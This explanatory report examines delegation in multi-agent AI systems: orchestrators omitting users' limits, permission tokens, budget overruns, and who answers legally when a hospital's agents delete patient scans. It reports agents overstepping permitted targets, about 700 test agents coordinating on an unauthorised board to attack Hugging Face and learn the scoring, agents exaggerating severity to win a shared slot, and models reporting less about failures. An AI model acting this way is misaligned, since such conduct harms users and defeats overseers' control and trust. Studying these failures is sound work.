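OpenAI's finding comes from some of the newest models available, so it isn't just a weakness of older ones. It also complicates the idea that better models will need less supervision. These models overstepped less often in the workplace tests, but in two other tests they told people less about what had gone wrong.

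### How orchestrators use their discretion

Instructions seldom say whether to use subagents for a particular task, so the orchestrator usually decides that as well. OpenAI's Model Spec requires authorisation, but a developer can give it in very general terms. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how eight models made this choice on 166 office tasks. Annotators had judged that 89 of the tasks needed subagents and that a single agent could handle the other 77 efficiently. The table gives the results for five of the models.

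| Model | Used subagents when it didn't need them | Didn't use subagents when it needed them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.5% | 7.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 64.9% | 8.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.8% | 39.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 16.8% | 50.5% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 9.0% | 79.7% |

All the models had the same guidance and examples on when to delegate, yet they behaved very differently. A hospital that switched models could find that several agents now handled tasks that a single agent used to handle, even though no one had changed the instructions.

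Delegating more did not reliably produce better work. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $4.20 more per task and succeeded less often when it could use subagents than when it worked alone. Kimi K3 cost $0.40 less per task with subagents, and its success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points. Orchestrators also accepted bad work. In more than half of the cases where a model succeeded alone but failed when it could delegate, it failed because a subagent's failure carried through to the result.

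The annotators may have been wrong about which tasks needed subagents. When Ding and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Flash the annotators' plan, it succeeded about as often as a single agent and took slightly fewer steps, but cost roughly three times as much. Some of the models that did not delegate may therefore have chosen sensibly.

Unnecessary delegation is still a problem for control, because every extra subagent needs an instruction, and the orchestrator may leave the user's limits out of it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which delegated most readily here, also dropped the user's limits most often in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

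In the best-known study of why multi-agent systems fail, Cemri and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 records of runs from seven systems. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) summarises how they sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the results. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes their conclusion that better models "will be insufficient" to remove all of these failures, because a group of capable individuals can still fail if its organisation is flawed. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes an early version of the work, in which clearer roles and improved orchestration did not solve the problem on their own either.

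The frequency of each failure has probably changed since then. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) found that most models it tested could not keep delegation coherent over several steps, but this has probably changed too, as those models include DeepSeek V3.1, which is well behind current ones. The point about organisation is less dated. In Xu and colleagues' hierarchies, putting a stronger model in charge of GPT-5.4 Nano workers more than doubled the rate of overstepping.

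### Agents that run real businesses

Andon Labs, which studies AI agents by letting them run real businesses, has tested instructions about as open as Hadfield and Koh's example of telling an agent to make $1 million. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents came up with their own business ideas and competed to make the most profit. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. The agents could create subagents but could not get help from people. They had to follow a few rules, such as no cold outreach to customers and delivery within 24 hours, and decided everything else themselves.

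All 15 businesses lost money. Andon Labs' figures give average losses of $203 for Claude's businesses, which made 11 sales in total, $256 for Gemini's, which made one, and $89 for GPT's, which made none. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra spent little on advertising and refused to accept websites' terms of service. Accepting terms commits someone to a contract, so that decision may be better left to a human. But no human was available, and an agent that waits for one may get little done. With only five businesses per model and just over three days of trading, the results are weak evidence of which model has better judgment.

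Andon Labs' longer experiments are anecdotal, but they reveal a problem that short tests can miss. The company told Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini, to run a profitable café in Stockholm, be friendly and work out the details itself. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona arranged electricity, permits and suppliers, but also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suggested that the agent forgot its earlier orders because they had dropped out of the text the model could see at one time.

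Similarly, an agent called Luna at the company's shop in San Francisco wrote a staff policy and later forgot it. In *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, Stan (2026) reports that someone had to remind Luna of the policy before it dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. In *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, Pandey (2026) reports that Luna only recommended the dismissal, and that people reviewed the decision and carried it out.

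In a firm, an earlier decision about an unclear case often guides later ones. An agent that forgets its decisions may fill the same gap in its instructions differently each time, making it hard for a manager to predict. Newer software may reduce this problem. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra can keep notes during long sessions in Codex instead of relying on repeated summaries, which can lose details.

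### Coordination that nobody authorised

In the most serious case so far, in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. OpenAI's staff had formal authority over the test, but the agents themselves decided to work together.

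OpenAI later drew on the incident to build a test of whether models go beyond their permitted targets when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI reports that, without the safeguards used in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. This is a reason to doubt that the rates of overstepping found in experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol apply to its successors. But a model that respects its own limits may still fail to pass them on to a subagent.

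The improvement is also hard to interpret because GPT-6 Astra more often recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access to the model, found little misbehaviour in its own tests. According to the AI publication Transformer, Apollo concluded that these low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

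## Permissions that narrow at each delegation

In Xu and colleagues' experiments, hierarchies of agents broke their users' limits partly because those limits existed only as text, which any supervisor could leave out of its next message. Software can keep some limits outside the conversation, where no agent can reword them. Such a permission is a specific right in Grossman and Hart's sense, because someone lists in advance what an agent may do. A program then refuses everything else.

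### What a delegation token contains

Many online services use a standard called OAuth, which lets people give a program access to their account without giving it their password. The program receives an access token, which it sends with each request. The token has a scope, such as permission to read files but not change them. According to *Beyond OAuth* (2026), access tokens are typically bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them.

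A token for a chain of agents has to identify who granted the authority and which agent received it. It also needs a scope, an expiry time and a way for the person who granted the authority to revoke it early. Finally, it needs attenuation, the rule that an agent can pass on only part of its own permissions.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that an extension of OAuth can already record that a subagent acts for an orchestrator, which acts for a manager. But the extension does not reduce the authority at each step, so the orchestrator could pass all of its authority to the subagent.

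*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes two kinds of token, Macaroons and Biscuits, that suit delegation chains better. Anyone who holds one can add restrictions, but nobody can remove them, because tampering with an earlier one invalidates the token's cryptographic signature. An agent with a token for twelve volumes can make one that works only for volume 3, but an agent that receives the narrower token can't turn it back into the original.

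### From the manager to the subagents

Suppose the hospital has 20 storage volumes, with 1 to 12 labelled non-clinical and 13 to 20 clinical. The manager lets the orchestrator delete files on the non-clinical volumes, spend up to $5,000 on computing and data transfer, and work for 24 hours. The hospital's permission server confirms that the manager has these rights, then signs a token for the orchestrator.

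The orchestrator derives two tokens from its own and signs each. One is for a subagent that removes duplicates, and the other for a subagent that deals with old files.

| Limit | Orchestrator | Duplicates subagent | Old-files subagent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | List, compress, move, delete | List, delete | List, compress, move, delete |
| Volumes | 1 to 12 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 12 |
| Spending | $5,000 | $2,000 | $2,500 |
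| Valid for | 24 hours | 12 hours | 18 hours |
| Further delegation | One level | None | None |

The old-files subagent can take every action and access every volume that the orchestrator can. Some versions of attenuation allow this. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes a format in which an agent can derive a token with "equal or narrower authority". *Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, is stricter and would let an agent pass on only the permissions the subtask requires.

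The stricter rule is harder to enforce because deciding which volumes a subtask needs takes judgement, whereas software can easily check that one list of volumes is contained in another. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that a system may rely on a model to choose a scope, while cryptography prevents later agents from expanding it. Attenuation therefore stops an orchestrator from granting permissions it doesn't have, but the orchestrator can still grant more than the subtask needs.

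### The check when a subagent acts

The duplicates subagent sees in the hospital's file index that a training video on volume 3 has a second copy on volume 14, a clinical volume. It asks the storage system to delete that copy. Before the storage system acts, a program outside the agents' control checks the request. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), this kind of check starts with the acting agent's token and works back to the original grant. Applied to the hospital, it would go as follows:

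1. Confirm that the orchestrator signed the subagent's token.
2. Confirm that the token's limits fit inside the orchestrator's.
3. Confirm that nobody has revoked either token.
4. Confirm that the hospital's permission server signed the orchestrator's token.
5. Compare the request with the subagent's permitted actions, volumes, spending and time.

The request fails at the last step because volume 14 is outside the subagent's scope. The orchestrator can't solve this by issuing a new token, because its own scope doesn't include volume 14 either. Only the manager, or someone else with rights over clinical volumes, can allow the deletion.

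If the second copy had been on volume 10, the check would still have refused the request, but the orchestrator could have issued a wider token. A refusal therefore sends the decision to the nearest party with the necessary permission, which may be another agent.

Revocation works through the same check. If the manager revokes the orchestrator's token, both subagents' tokens fail the next time the subagents try to use them. This is more reliable than sending the subagents a message to stop, although it can't reverse a deletion that has already happened.

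The storage system does need to be notified of the revocation. Niyikiza's format, an individual proposal and not an adopted standard, lets a system verify a whole chain offline. But an offline system won't receive recent revocations, so tokens that rely on offline checks should expire quickly. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a system called VERA that lets a shared agent keep its access while at least one independent chain of authorisation remains valid. After a manager revokes one chain, the agent may therefore still be able to reach the files on another department's behalf.

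### Who may pass authority on

An agent may be good at deleting files but bad at judging whether another agent should be allowed to. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest meta-permissions, which control what permissions an agent may grant. An agent that can't judge other agents well might need an outside verifier's approval before passing on a permission. In high-stakes fields such as healthcare, agents would get access only when they need it and only for the length of the task. If an agent started to behave suspiciously, the system would cancel its access tokens throughout the delegation chain.

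Tomašev and colleagues propose to build all this on Macaroons or Biscuits, but theirs is a conceptual framework and they report no experiments.

In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) define the forms of delegation more precisely. They store delegations as relationships in a central database, so the system can check the chain's current state each time an agent acts. The hospital examples in the table are illustrative.

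| Type of delegation | Rule | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The agent may do whatever the person could | The orchestrator gets all the manager's access |
| Scoped | The agent gets only some actions or resources | Deletion on volumes 1 to 12 |
| Conditional | The permission holds only in certain circumstances | Access only from the hospital's network |
| Depth-bounded | The authority can pass down only so many steps | Subagents can't create subagents |
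| Temporal | The permission has time limits | Access for 24 hours |
| Group | Several people must approve | Two of three managers agree |

Ibrahim and Li prove that their system lets an agent open a file only if three conditions hold. A human must have permission to open it, a chain of valid delegations must connect that human to the agent, and the agent must be active in a part of the organisation that covers the file. If someone removes the only chain that connects the agent to an authorised human, the agent loses access.

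The proof guarantees that a subagent can't do more than the human manager at the top of the chain could, but it doesn't rule out the subagent doing more than the orchestrator directly above it could. Ibrahim and Li leave the rules for comparing scopes to each system's designers.

The tests measured the speed of permission checks in 13 simulated organisations modelled on Google Drive and Slack. They ran 1,000 operations in each organisation, the largest of which had about 786,000 recorded relationships. The median check took less than 7 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a hospital to check every action. In the largest cases, adding agents roughly doubled the average time for a check but raised the median by only about 20% to 30%. No real AI agents took part, so the tests don't show how well agents would work under these rules.

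### Budgets that agents can overspend

Two subagents can share permission to delete files on volume 3, but a budget has to be divided between them because each dollar can be spent only once. In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) propose a conservation rule under which the budgets an agent gives its subagents can't add up to more than its own. They also recommend keeping 10% to 15% in reserve. The hospital's orchestrator follows both rules by handing out $4,500 and keeping $500. If the duplicates subagent finishes after spending $1,200, its unused $800 returns to the reserve, bringing it to $1,300.

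An Agent Contract specifies an agent's inputs, outputs, skills, resources and time, what counts as success, and when the agent must stop. Ye and Tan describe two agents in a research system without such a contract that kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days in late 2025. The team that ran them received a $47,000 bill.

The framework has some experimental support. Ye and Tan ran four experiments with two small Gemini 2.5 models, which newer models now outperform. The text tokens in the table are the small pieces of text a language model reads and writes, and are unrelated to delegation tokens.

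| Task | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and reviewing code | 70 | 90% fewer text tokens with limits; 52.9% solved, compared with 60.0% without |
| Research by three agents | 50 | Allocations never exceeded the total; the software stopped one agent that overspent |
| Logic puzzles | 50 | 70% solved under the tightest contract and 86% under the loosest |
| Crisis messages | 24 | 23% fewer text tokens with limits, at similar quality |

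The 90% saving probably had little to do with the token limit. Agents with a contract used an average of 3,461 of the 50,000 text tokens allowed, so most were far below the limit. They also had at most three rounds of revision, versus six for the other group, and prompts that told them how much of their budget remained. The lower success rate was not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss.

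The agent that overspent had used 56,000 text tokens from a budget of 40,000 when the software stopped it. A monitor can count the tokens used by a call to a model only after the call ends, so it can block the next call but not the current one. The same 40% overshoot would take the old-files subagent from $2,500 to $3,500, and the orchestrator's $500 reserve could not cover the extra $1,000.

Agents can also overspend when messages get lost. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a grant that covers two payments, one for each of two agents. The first agent sends its payment, but the confirmation never arrives, so the system treats the payment as failed and returns the money to the budget. The second agent, which has already made its own payment, spends the returned money, and then the first agent's payment goes through. The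 agents have made three payments with permission for two, even though the system's records never showed more than the total allocated.

Zhu and Wang avoid this by keeping the money reserved until the system has confirmed the payment's outcome. The budget limit held in their simulations of crashes, lost connections and duplicate messages, but they haven't tested the method in a live product. They cite earlier work that documents 63 budget overruns in systems already in use.

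### Limits in current products

Products have simpler limits. By default, OpenAI's Codex lets an agent create subagents but prevents those subagents from creating their own, and it allows at most six open agent threads at a time. OpenAI advises against raising the depth limit without a specific need, because a broad instruction to delegate could then lead to repeated rounds of new agents. OpenAI's multi-agent feature for developers has no fixed depth limit.

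In June 2026, OpenAI added more controls to Codex. According to *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets*, developers can turn delegation off, allow it only when the user asks, or let Codex decide. They can also set a budget of text tokens for all the agents in a thread, and Codex stops the current turn when the budget runs out.

If someone copies a thread, however, the copy starts with its own budget, so several copies can together use far more than the original limit. A later guide, *Rollout Token Budgets and Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026), describes the budget as a soft limit and recommends a margin for agents that are still working when the budget runs out. If six agents can each use 20,000 text tokens in a turn, the margin should be 120,000 tokens.

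Codex also runs agents in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach. A subagent inherits its parent's sandbox and can't loosen the restrictions, so it has the same access as its parent unless the developer sets tighter limits.

### A deletion that every check allows

Six hours into the project, the old-files subagent finds the patient scans on volume 9 and asks to delete them. Its token is genuine, hasn't been revoked and expires in 12 hours. The token allows deletion on volumes 1 to 12, and deleting files costs nothing. The storage system therefore deletes the scans.

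The storage system never received the manager's condition, "without disturbing clinical work". It had only a list of volume numbers, chosen by their labels. Whoever mislabelled volume 9, perhaps years earlier, had in effect given the agents permission to delete the scans.

When an agent may take only the actions on a list, the person who granted the permissions keeps residual control over all other actions. An agent permitted to delete files still decides which ones to delete and when. A tighter scope leaves fewer of these decisions to the agent, but some remain as long as it can delete anything.

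*Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) illustrates the difference with an experiment in which pairs of agents handled simulated security incidents. Each agent was responsible for one incident but had technical permission to change the other's. The two competed for a shared slot that each needed in order to finish on time. Kanchi ran each of three models 40 times without a scope check and 40 times with one.

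| Model | Runs in which an agent changed the other's incident, without the check | Runs in which the other agent missed its deadline, without the check | Both figures with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27 | 15 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24 | 14 | 0 |
| GLM-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The check stopped agents from changing each other's incidents by design. The drop in missed deadlines is more informative because it means most of the harm came from actions outside the agents' scope. But some agents still exaggerated the severity of their own incident to get the shared slot, which the check allowed because each agent was responsible for its own incident.

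Separate actions can also cause harm together. Suppose volumes 3 and 5 each hold a copy of a signed supplier contract. The duplicates subagent deletes one copy because the other remains, and the old-files subagent deletes the other because nobody has opened it in years. Both deletions are within scope, but the hospital has lost the contract. The system in *Bounded Agents* keeps a session history so that it can reject prohibited combinations, according to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, but someone still has to think of the dangerous combination in advance.

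### Limits on purpose, and what they cost

Ideally, the manager would have given permission to delete only files that no clinician will need, but ordinary software can't check that. Even a simple limit can be hard to express. *Beyond OAuth* explains that an OAuth scope can let a program transfer money but can't limit it to sending $100 to Bob. An extension can add those details, but each transfer then needs its own permission, so the user again has to confirm every step. The paper proposes having a language model translate natural language into precise rules once, in advance, so that ordinary software can do the later checks. In the hospital, that translation would have happened before anyone knew about the scans.

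*SentinelAgent* (2026) proposes a token that includes a statement of intent and a numerical representation of its meaning. The token might catch a subagent that started emailing files to strangers. It would be less likely to protect the scans, because deleting files that nobody has opened for seven years fits the aim of cutting storage costs.

Other researchers have run into the same difficulty. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) tested narrow permissions for individual tasks, but these were written by hand rather than derived from the instructions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls it an open problem to describe a task's scope precisely enough for machines while keeping the description understandable to users.

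A second model could review each action before it happens. Kanchi tested a reviewer that blocked every attempt to change another agent's incident. It added 10 to 30 model calls per run, with a median of 0.82 seconds per call. But it judged requests by the incident they named, not by their effects, so it let agents exaggerate the severity of their own incidents. In one run, this made the other agent miss its deadline. In a separate demonstration, the reviewer blocked a change that would have helped the other agent.

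A better reviewer might open the files, recognise the scans and stop the deletion. It would then be deciding what the manager's instruction meant in a case the manager hadn't considered. Some of the subagent's real authority would pass to the reviewer rather than the manager.

The agents may also hold back on their own. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 never interfered with the other agent in 100 of Kanchi's runs, although Opus 5.5 showed signs of knowing it was in a test. About 88% of the refusals mentioned harm or fairness, while only 28% mentioned who was responsible for what. The subagent has permission to delete the scans, so concern about harm is what might protect them. But a hospital that counts on this is relying on the agent's judgement, and the token was supposed to make that unnecessary.

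The manager could instead require a new permission for any folder that contains medical images. Suppose the agents want to delete 4,000 folders, of which 200 contain such images, and five of those contain scans that a patient may need. At three minutes each, the 200 requests would take the manager ten hours. If each wrongful deletion would cost $50,000, the rule could save $250,000 and would be well worth the time.

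That assumes the manager reads the last request as carefully as the first. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests may start to approve them without much thought. They recommend interrupting people only when stakes or uncertainty are high. Waiting also uses up a token's time, so if the manager takes a day to answer, the old-files subagent's 18 hours will have run out and it will need a new token as well.

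Changing the permitted action would require fewer interruptions. The manager could replace the right to delete files with a right to move them to a holding area that empties after 90 days. The subagents could then keep working without approval, and the hospital could recover anything they had moved by mistake. The hospital would have to pay for another 90 days of storage, and someone would still need to check the holding area before it emptied.

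## Who answers for what the agents do

Suppose the old-files subagent uses a valid permission to delete the scans on volume 9, and a patient returns a year later needing one. No check failed and no agent disobeyed an order. The patient still wants an explanation, and perhaps compensation, but several people and companies could each plausibly refer the patient to another.

### Causing harm, paying for it and explaining it

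On the simplest test, someone causes an outcome if it would not have happened without them. The loss of the scans had many such causes. The subagent deleted them, the orchestrator assigned it the volume, the manager allowed deletion, and somebody had mislabelled the volume years earlier. The test can't settle who should answer for the loss, because it picks out nearly everyone involved.

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or accept a penalty, and it can fall on someone who did nothing wrong. If a hospital porter carelessly runs a trolley into a visitor, the hospital normally has to pay, however well it chose and trained the porter. Accountability also involves explaining what happened, and someone held accountable can lose their job or reputation. An insurer that pays the visitor's claim has met a liability, but nobody expects it to explain the accident.

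An AI agent can cause harm and write a fluent account of what it did. But it has no money, job or standing to lose, so it can't be accountable in the full sense.

### Subagents in agency law

Agency law covers people who pass work on to others to do on their behalf. The usual starting point in the United States is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), which isn't a statute, but courts often follow it. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents.

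Under section 3.15 of the full Restatement, a subagent is a person whom an agent appoints to do work that the agent has agreed to do for a principal. The agent needs authority to make the appointment and is responsible to the principal for how the subagent behaves.

Suppose the hospital hires a records company to thin out its archive. With the hospital's permission, the company brings in a freelance archivist, who throws away the wrong scans. The hospital can claim its loss from the records company without showing that the company chose the archivist carelessly. The company can then try to recover the money from the archivist.

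The rule does not cover everyone who recruits someone else. A department head who hires a clerk for the hospital doesn't personally answer for everything the clerk does, because both work for the hospital. Lawyers call them coagents.

Agency law also has a test for gaps in instructions. According to the American Law Institute, an agent has actual authority to take an action if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it to do so. A court can ask the archivist why it seemed reasonable to throw away the scans. It is much less clear what it would mean for a subagent built on a language model to hold a reasonable belief.

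### When the appointing agent is software

The orchestrator does much the same job as the records company, but the subagent rule applies only to persons, meaning individuals, organisations and other bodies that can hold rights and owe duties. The Restatement's commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. The orchestrator therefore owes the hospital nothing, and even if the hospital could win a case against it, it would have no assets to collect.

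This may make little difference to the patient. If the agents are only tools, the hospital can't blame them any more than it could blame a shredder. The hospital is worse off, however, because it can no longer claim from an intermediary. Suppose it pays the patient $50,000. It could have recovered all of that from the records company. With an orchestrator, it can claim only under its contract with the software company. If that contract caps claims at one year's fees, say $12,000, the hospital bears the other $38,000.

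The hospital's responsibility depends a lot on what it bought. If the software company promised to clean up the storage and ran the agents itself, a court could treat the company as the party that took on the work and the agents as its tools. The hospital would then have roughly the protection that the subagent rule gives. If the hospital licensed the software and ran it itself, the software was the hospital's own tool, so that protection would not apply.

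The duty to answer could fall on any of four parties.

| Party | What it decided | Why it might object |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | To use agents and let them delete files | Never saw the decision about the scans |
| Hospital | How to label and back up its storage, and who ran the project | Relied on software it could not inspect |
| Software company | The agents' tools, standing instructions and default limits | Did not know that the label was wrong |
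| AI company | How to train the model and which rules to give it | Did not know about the task at all |

It may not even be clear whom the agents were working for. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, describe "shadow principals", such as developers, platforms or advertisers, whose interests an agent may serve without its user noticing. If the software company earned a fifth of the savings and had tuned the orchestrator to favour deletion, it would have a weak case for making the hospital pay. But the hospital would struggle to prove this, because users can't see most of what shapes an agent's behaviour.

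### Should accountability follow residual control?

The economics of residual control suggests that whoever holds it should answer for the results. The argument runs as follows:

1. Instructions have gaps, so some harm comes from decisions that nobody made in advance.
2. Somebody has the right to make those decisions, even if they let an agent exercise it.
3. The holder of that right can prevent some of the harm, by deciding personally, narrowing the agents' scope or not using agents.
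4. People take more care when they bear the cost of carelessness.
5. There will therefore be less harm if the holder of residual control answers for it.

Fairness is another argument for holding the hospital responsible. It gains if the agents save money, so it should not leave the losses to its patients. Agency law rests partly on the same idea, since people could otherwise escape the consequences of their choices by acting through someone else.

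The claim that the holder can prevent the harm is the weakest part of the argument, because it assumes that a right to decide comes with the ability to decide well. People with formal authority often lack real authority. The manager, for example, has time to check only a few of the agents' decisions. Threatening to punish the manager would not create more time for checking, but it might lead the manager to ban useful agents or keep quiet about mistakes.

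However, the manager chose with full knowledge to allow permanent deletion when a 90-day holding area was available, and to rely on the volume labels without having anyone check a sample. It is reasonable to expect the manager to answer for those choices. If the hospital had bought a product with no holding area, or given the manager no time to check, the executives who made those decisions should answer for them. On this version of the principle, people are accountable for what they could actually decide, including how much to delegate. The hospital can still be liable to the patient for the whole loss.

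The AI company, by contrast, can change how its model treats old files for every customer at once, but it knows nothing about volume 9. Some precautions don't require any knowledge of the task. If a model often leaves out the user's limits when it instructs subagents, the company that trains it is much better placed to fix the fault than any one hospital. It makes sense for developers to answer for faults that recur across customers, and for the hospital to answer for facts that only it could know, such as what was on a mislabelled volume.

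### When many parties contributed

The argument also assumes that one party holds residual control, but in the hospital's case several parties could each have prevented the loss. An example with invented figures shows why it matters how the law divides the cost.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of losing the scans, and losing them would cost $100,000. The expected loss is then $10,000. The hospital can halve the chance by spending $2,000 to check its labels. The AI company can also halve it by spending $1,000 per hospital to train its model to stop at medical images. If both act, the precautions cost $3,000 and the expected loss falls to $2,500. The total is $5,500, which is less than if only one of them acts or neither does.

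| Who pays for lost scans | Hospital checks labels | AI company improves model | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital | Yes | No | $7,000 |
| The AI company | No | Yes | $6,000 |
| Each pays half | No | Yes | $6,000 |
| Whoever skipped their own precaution | Yes | Yes | $5,500 |

Splitting the loss equally would not give the hospital enough reason to check the labels. Once the AI company has improved its model, the check would reduce the expected loss by another $2,500. The hospital would save only $1,250 of that, which is less than the $2,000 the check costs.

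The rule in the last row works because anyone who skips a worthwhile precaution risks paying for the whole loss. When everyone has been careful, patients bear the remaining $2,500 of expected loss. With these numbers, the law could make the hospital pay that too without changing either party's behaviour.

Either version requires a court to work out which precautions were reasonable and who took them. Readable audit records would help. If the agents exchange encrypted messages, as in OpenAI's multi-agent feature, the hospital might be unable to show whether the orchestrator had passed on the manager's condition. The calculation also assumes that the parties can't agree on precautions by contract. A large hospital group might be able to negotiate such a contract with an AI company, but a small clinic probably couldn't.

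### Responsibility gaps

Some philosophers doubt that anyone deserves blame in cases like this. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argues that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it well enough. Neither the maker nor the operator of a learning machine can predict what it will do after it has learned from new experience, so it would be unjust to hold either of them responsible. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap that its usual ideas of responsibility can't fill.

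People can foresee a type of accident without foreseeing the details. A dog's owner doesn't know whom it will bite, but still has to keep hold of the lead. Nobody at the hospital could have predicted that a subagent would delete these particular scans that afternoon, but anyone might have guessed that agents allowed to delete thousands of files would eventually delete the wrong ones. People decide to run an unpredictable system, and they can be asked to justify that decision.

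*The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) traces part of the problem to the word "autonomous". Engineers use it for a system that works without a prompt at every step. In moral philosophy after Kant, it describes a being that can give itself moral law, which no current AI system can do. When a company attributes a failure to its system's autonomy, it suggests the philosophical meaning and draws attention away from the people who set the permissions, designed the training and approved the deployment.

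That is a good reason to question those people, but it doesn't show that any of them did wrong. Medsker and Virmani accept that perhaps no one controls every link in the chain, and that agents can act faster than people can intervene. A harm can result from a dozen human decisions, each sensible given what the person knew.

Sven Nyholm argues in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018) that machines such as self-driving cars act in collaboration with the people who start them, supervise them and can stop or modify them. It is then useful to ask who has these roles. In a delegation chain, it is usually clear who starts the agents and who can stop them. It is harder to say who supervises them, because the manager may supervise thousands of decisions in name only.

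Liability without fault covers much of what is left, because the patient can receive compensation whether or not anyone deserves blame. Any responsibility gap that remains mostly concerns blame, and a patient who wanted someone to accept that they had done wrong may not get that.

### Moral crumple zones

Madeleine Clare Elish worries about the opposite mistake of blaming someone who had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a crash, protecting the technology and its makers. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, leaving the pilots to handle a confusing situation with little warning. Many accounts of the crash focused on the pilots'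 errors.

The law can produce the same pattern. In 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. The driver had been looking at a phone and deserved blame, but federal investigators also criticised Uber's safety practices, including its weak safeguards against drivers losing concentration on a dull task.

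Elish's idea is therefore a reason to ask whether the operator had the time, information and authority to change the outcome, not a general excuse for operators. A hospital could easily fail that test by making one employee accountable for reviewing everything its agents do. Reviewers can easily miss most of the errors in AI work, as the managers in Wiles and colleagues' experiment did. Making reviewers answer for every error they miss would provide someone to blame, but they would not necessarily catch more errors.

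Medsker and Virmani extend the worry to less visible workers. Supposedly autonomous systems often depend on data annotators, content moderators and junior operators on short contracts, who correct mistakes and may be exposed to liability for the ones they miss.

### A registered human or an artificial legal person

Hadfield and Koh describe two ways to make sure someone answers for an agent that enters into contracts or transactions. The law could require every agent to have a registered person or organisation that is accountable for everything the agent does. Or the law could make the agent itself a legal person, as it did with the corporation.

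Registration would save the patient from working out whom to sue. But Hadfield and Koh point out that the law seldom makes people liable for actions they could not foresee or avoid. Even strict product liability, which doesn't depend on carelessness, has exceptions for harms caused by consumers' unforeseeable behaviour. Agency law normally limits a principal's liability to what the agent had actual authority to do, or what the principal led outsiders to believe it could do. It is hard to say where that authority ends when the instruction is as open as "make $1 million". It is also unclear whether users will have reliable technical ways to limit their agents, and it seems harsh to make them answer for everything if they don't.

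Registering every agent in a delegation chain would be difficult in practice, because an orchestrator may create subagents that exist for only ten minutes. It would be simpler to register the orchestrator and make the person responsible for it answer for every agent below it. This would amount to the old subagent rule with a human or firm in the orchestrator's place. The law would also have to stop companies from registering a junior employee, who would become a moral crumple zone, or a shell company with no money.

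If agents were legal persons, people could sue them directly. Hadfield and Koh note that the agents would need assets in their own name and under their control, which a court could seize to pay damages. The risk is that an agent's assets would be much smaller than the harm it could do. If an agent holds $5,000 and has a 1% chance of causing a $50,000 loss, the expected harm is $500, but the agent's backers expect to lose only $50. They would not pay $200 for a safeguard that removed the risk, even though it would prevent $500 in expected harm.

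Compulsory insurance could cover the shortfall, and insurers might insist on the safeguard. But the threat of losing money deters a corporation because people own and run it, and it may not deter an agent. The incentive therefore has to reach the people who design and deploy the agent, and legal personhood could shield them from it.

Hadfield and Koh do not choose between these routes. They also ask what records should follow an agent. A permanent blacklist could be too harsh after an accidental breach, but an agent that could erase or falsify its history would avoid accountability for what it had done. A record attached to a subagent that runs for only ten minutes would be useless, so the record would have to follow the model, the developer's configuration or the firm that ran it.

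### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act divides most duties between providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, who use them under their own authority. Both must be people or organisations, so an orchestrator cannot be either. In the hospital example, the software company is probably the provider and the hospital the deployer.

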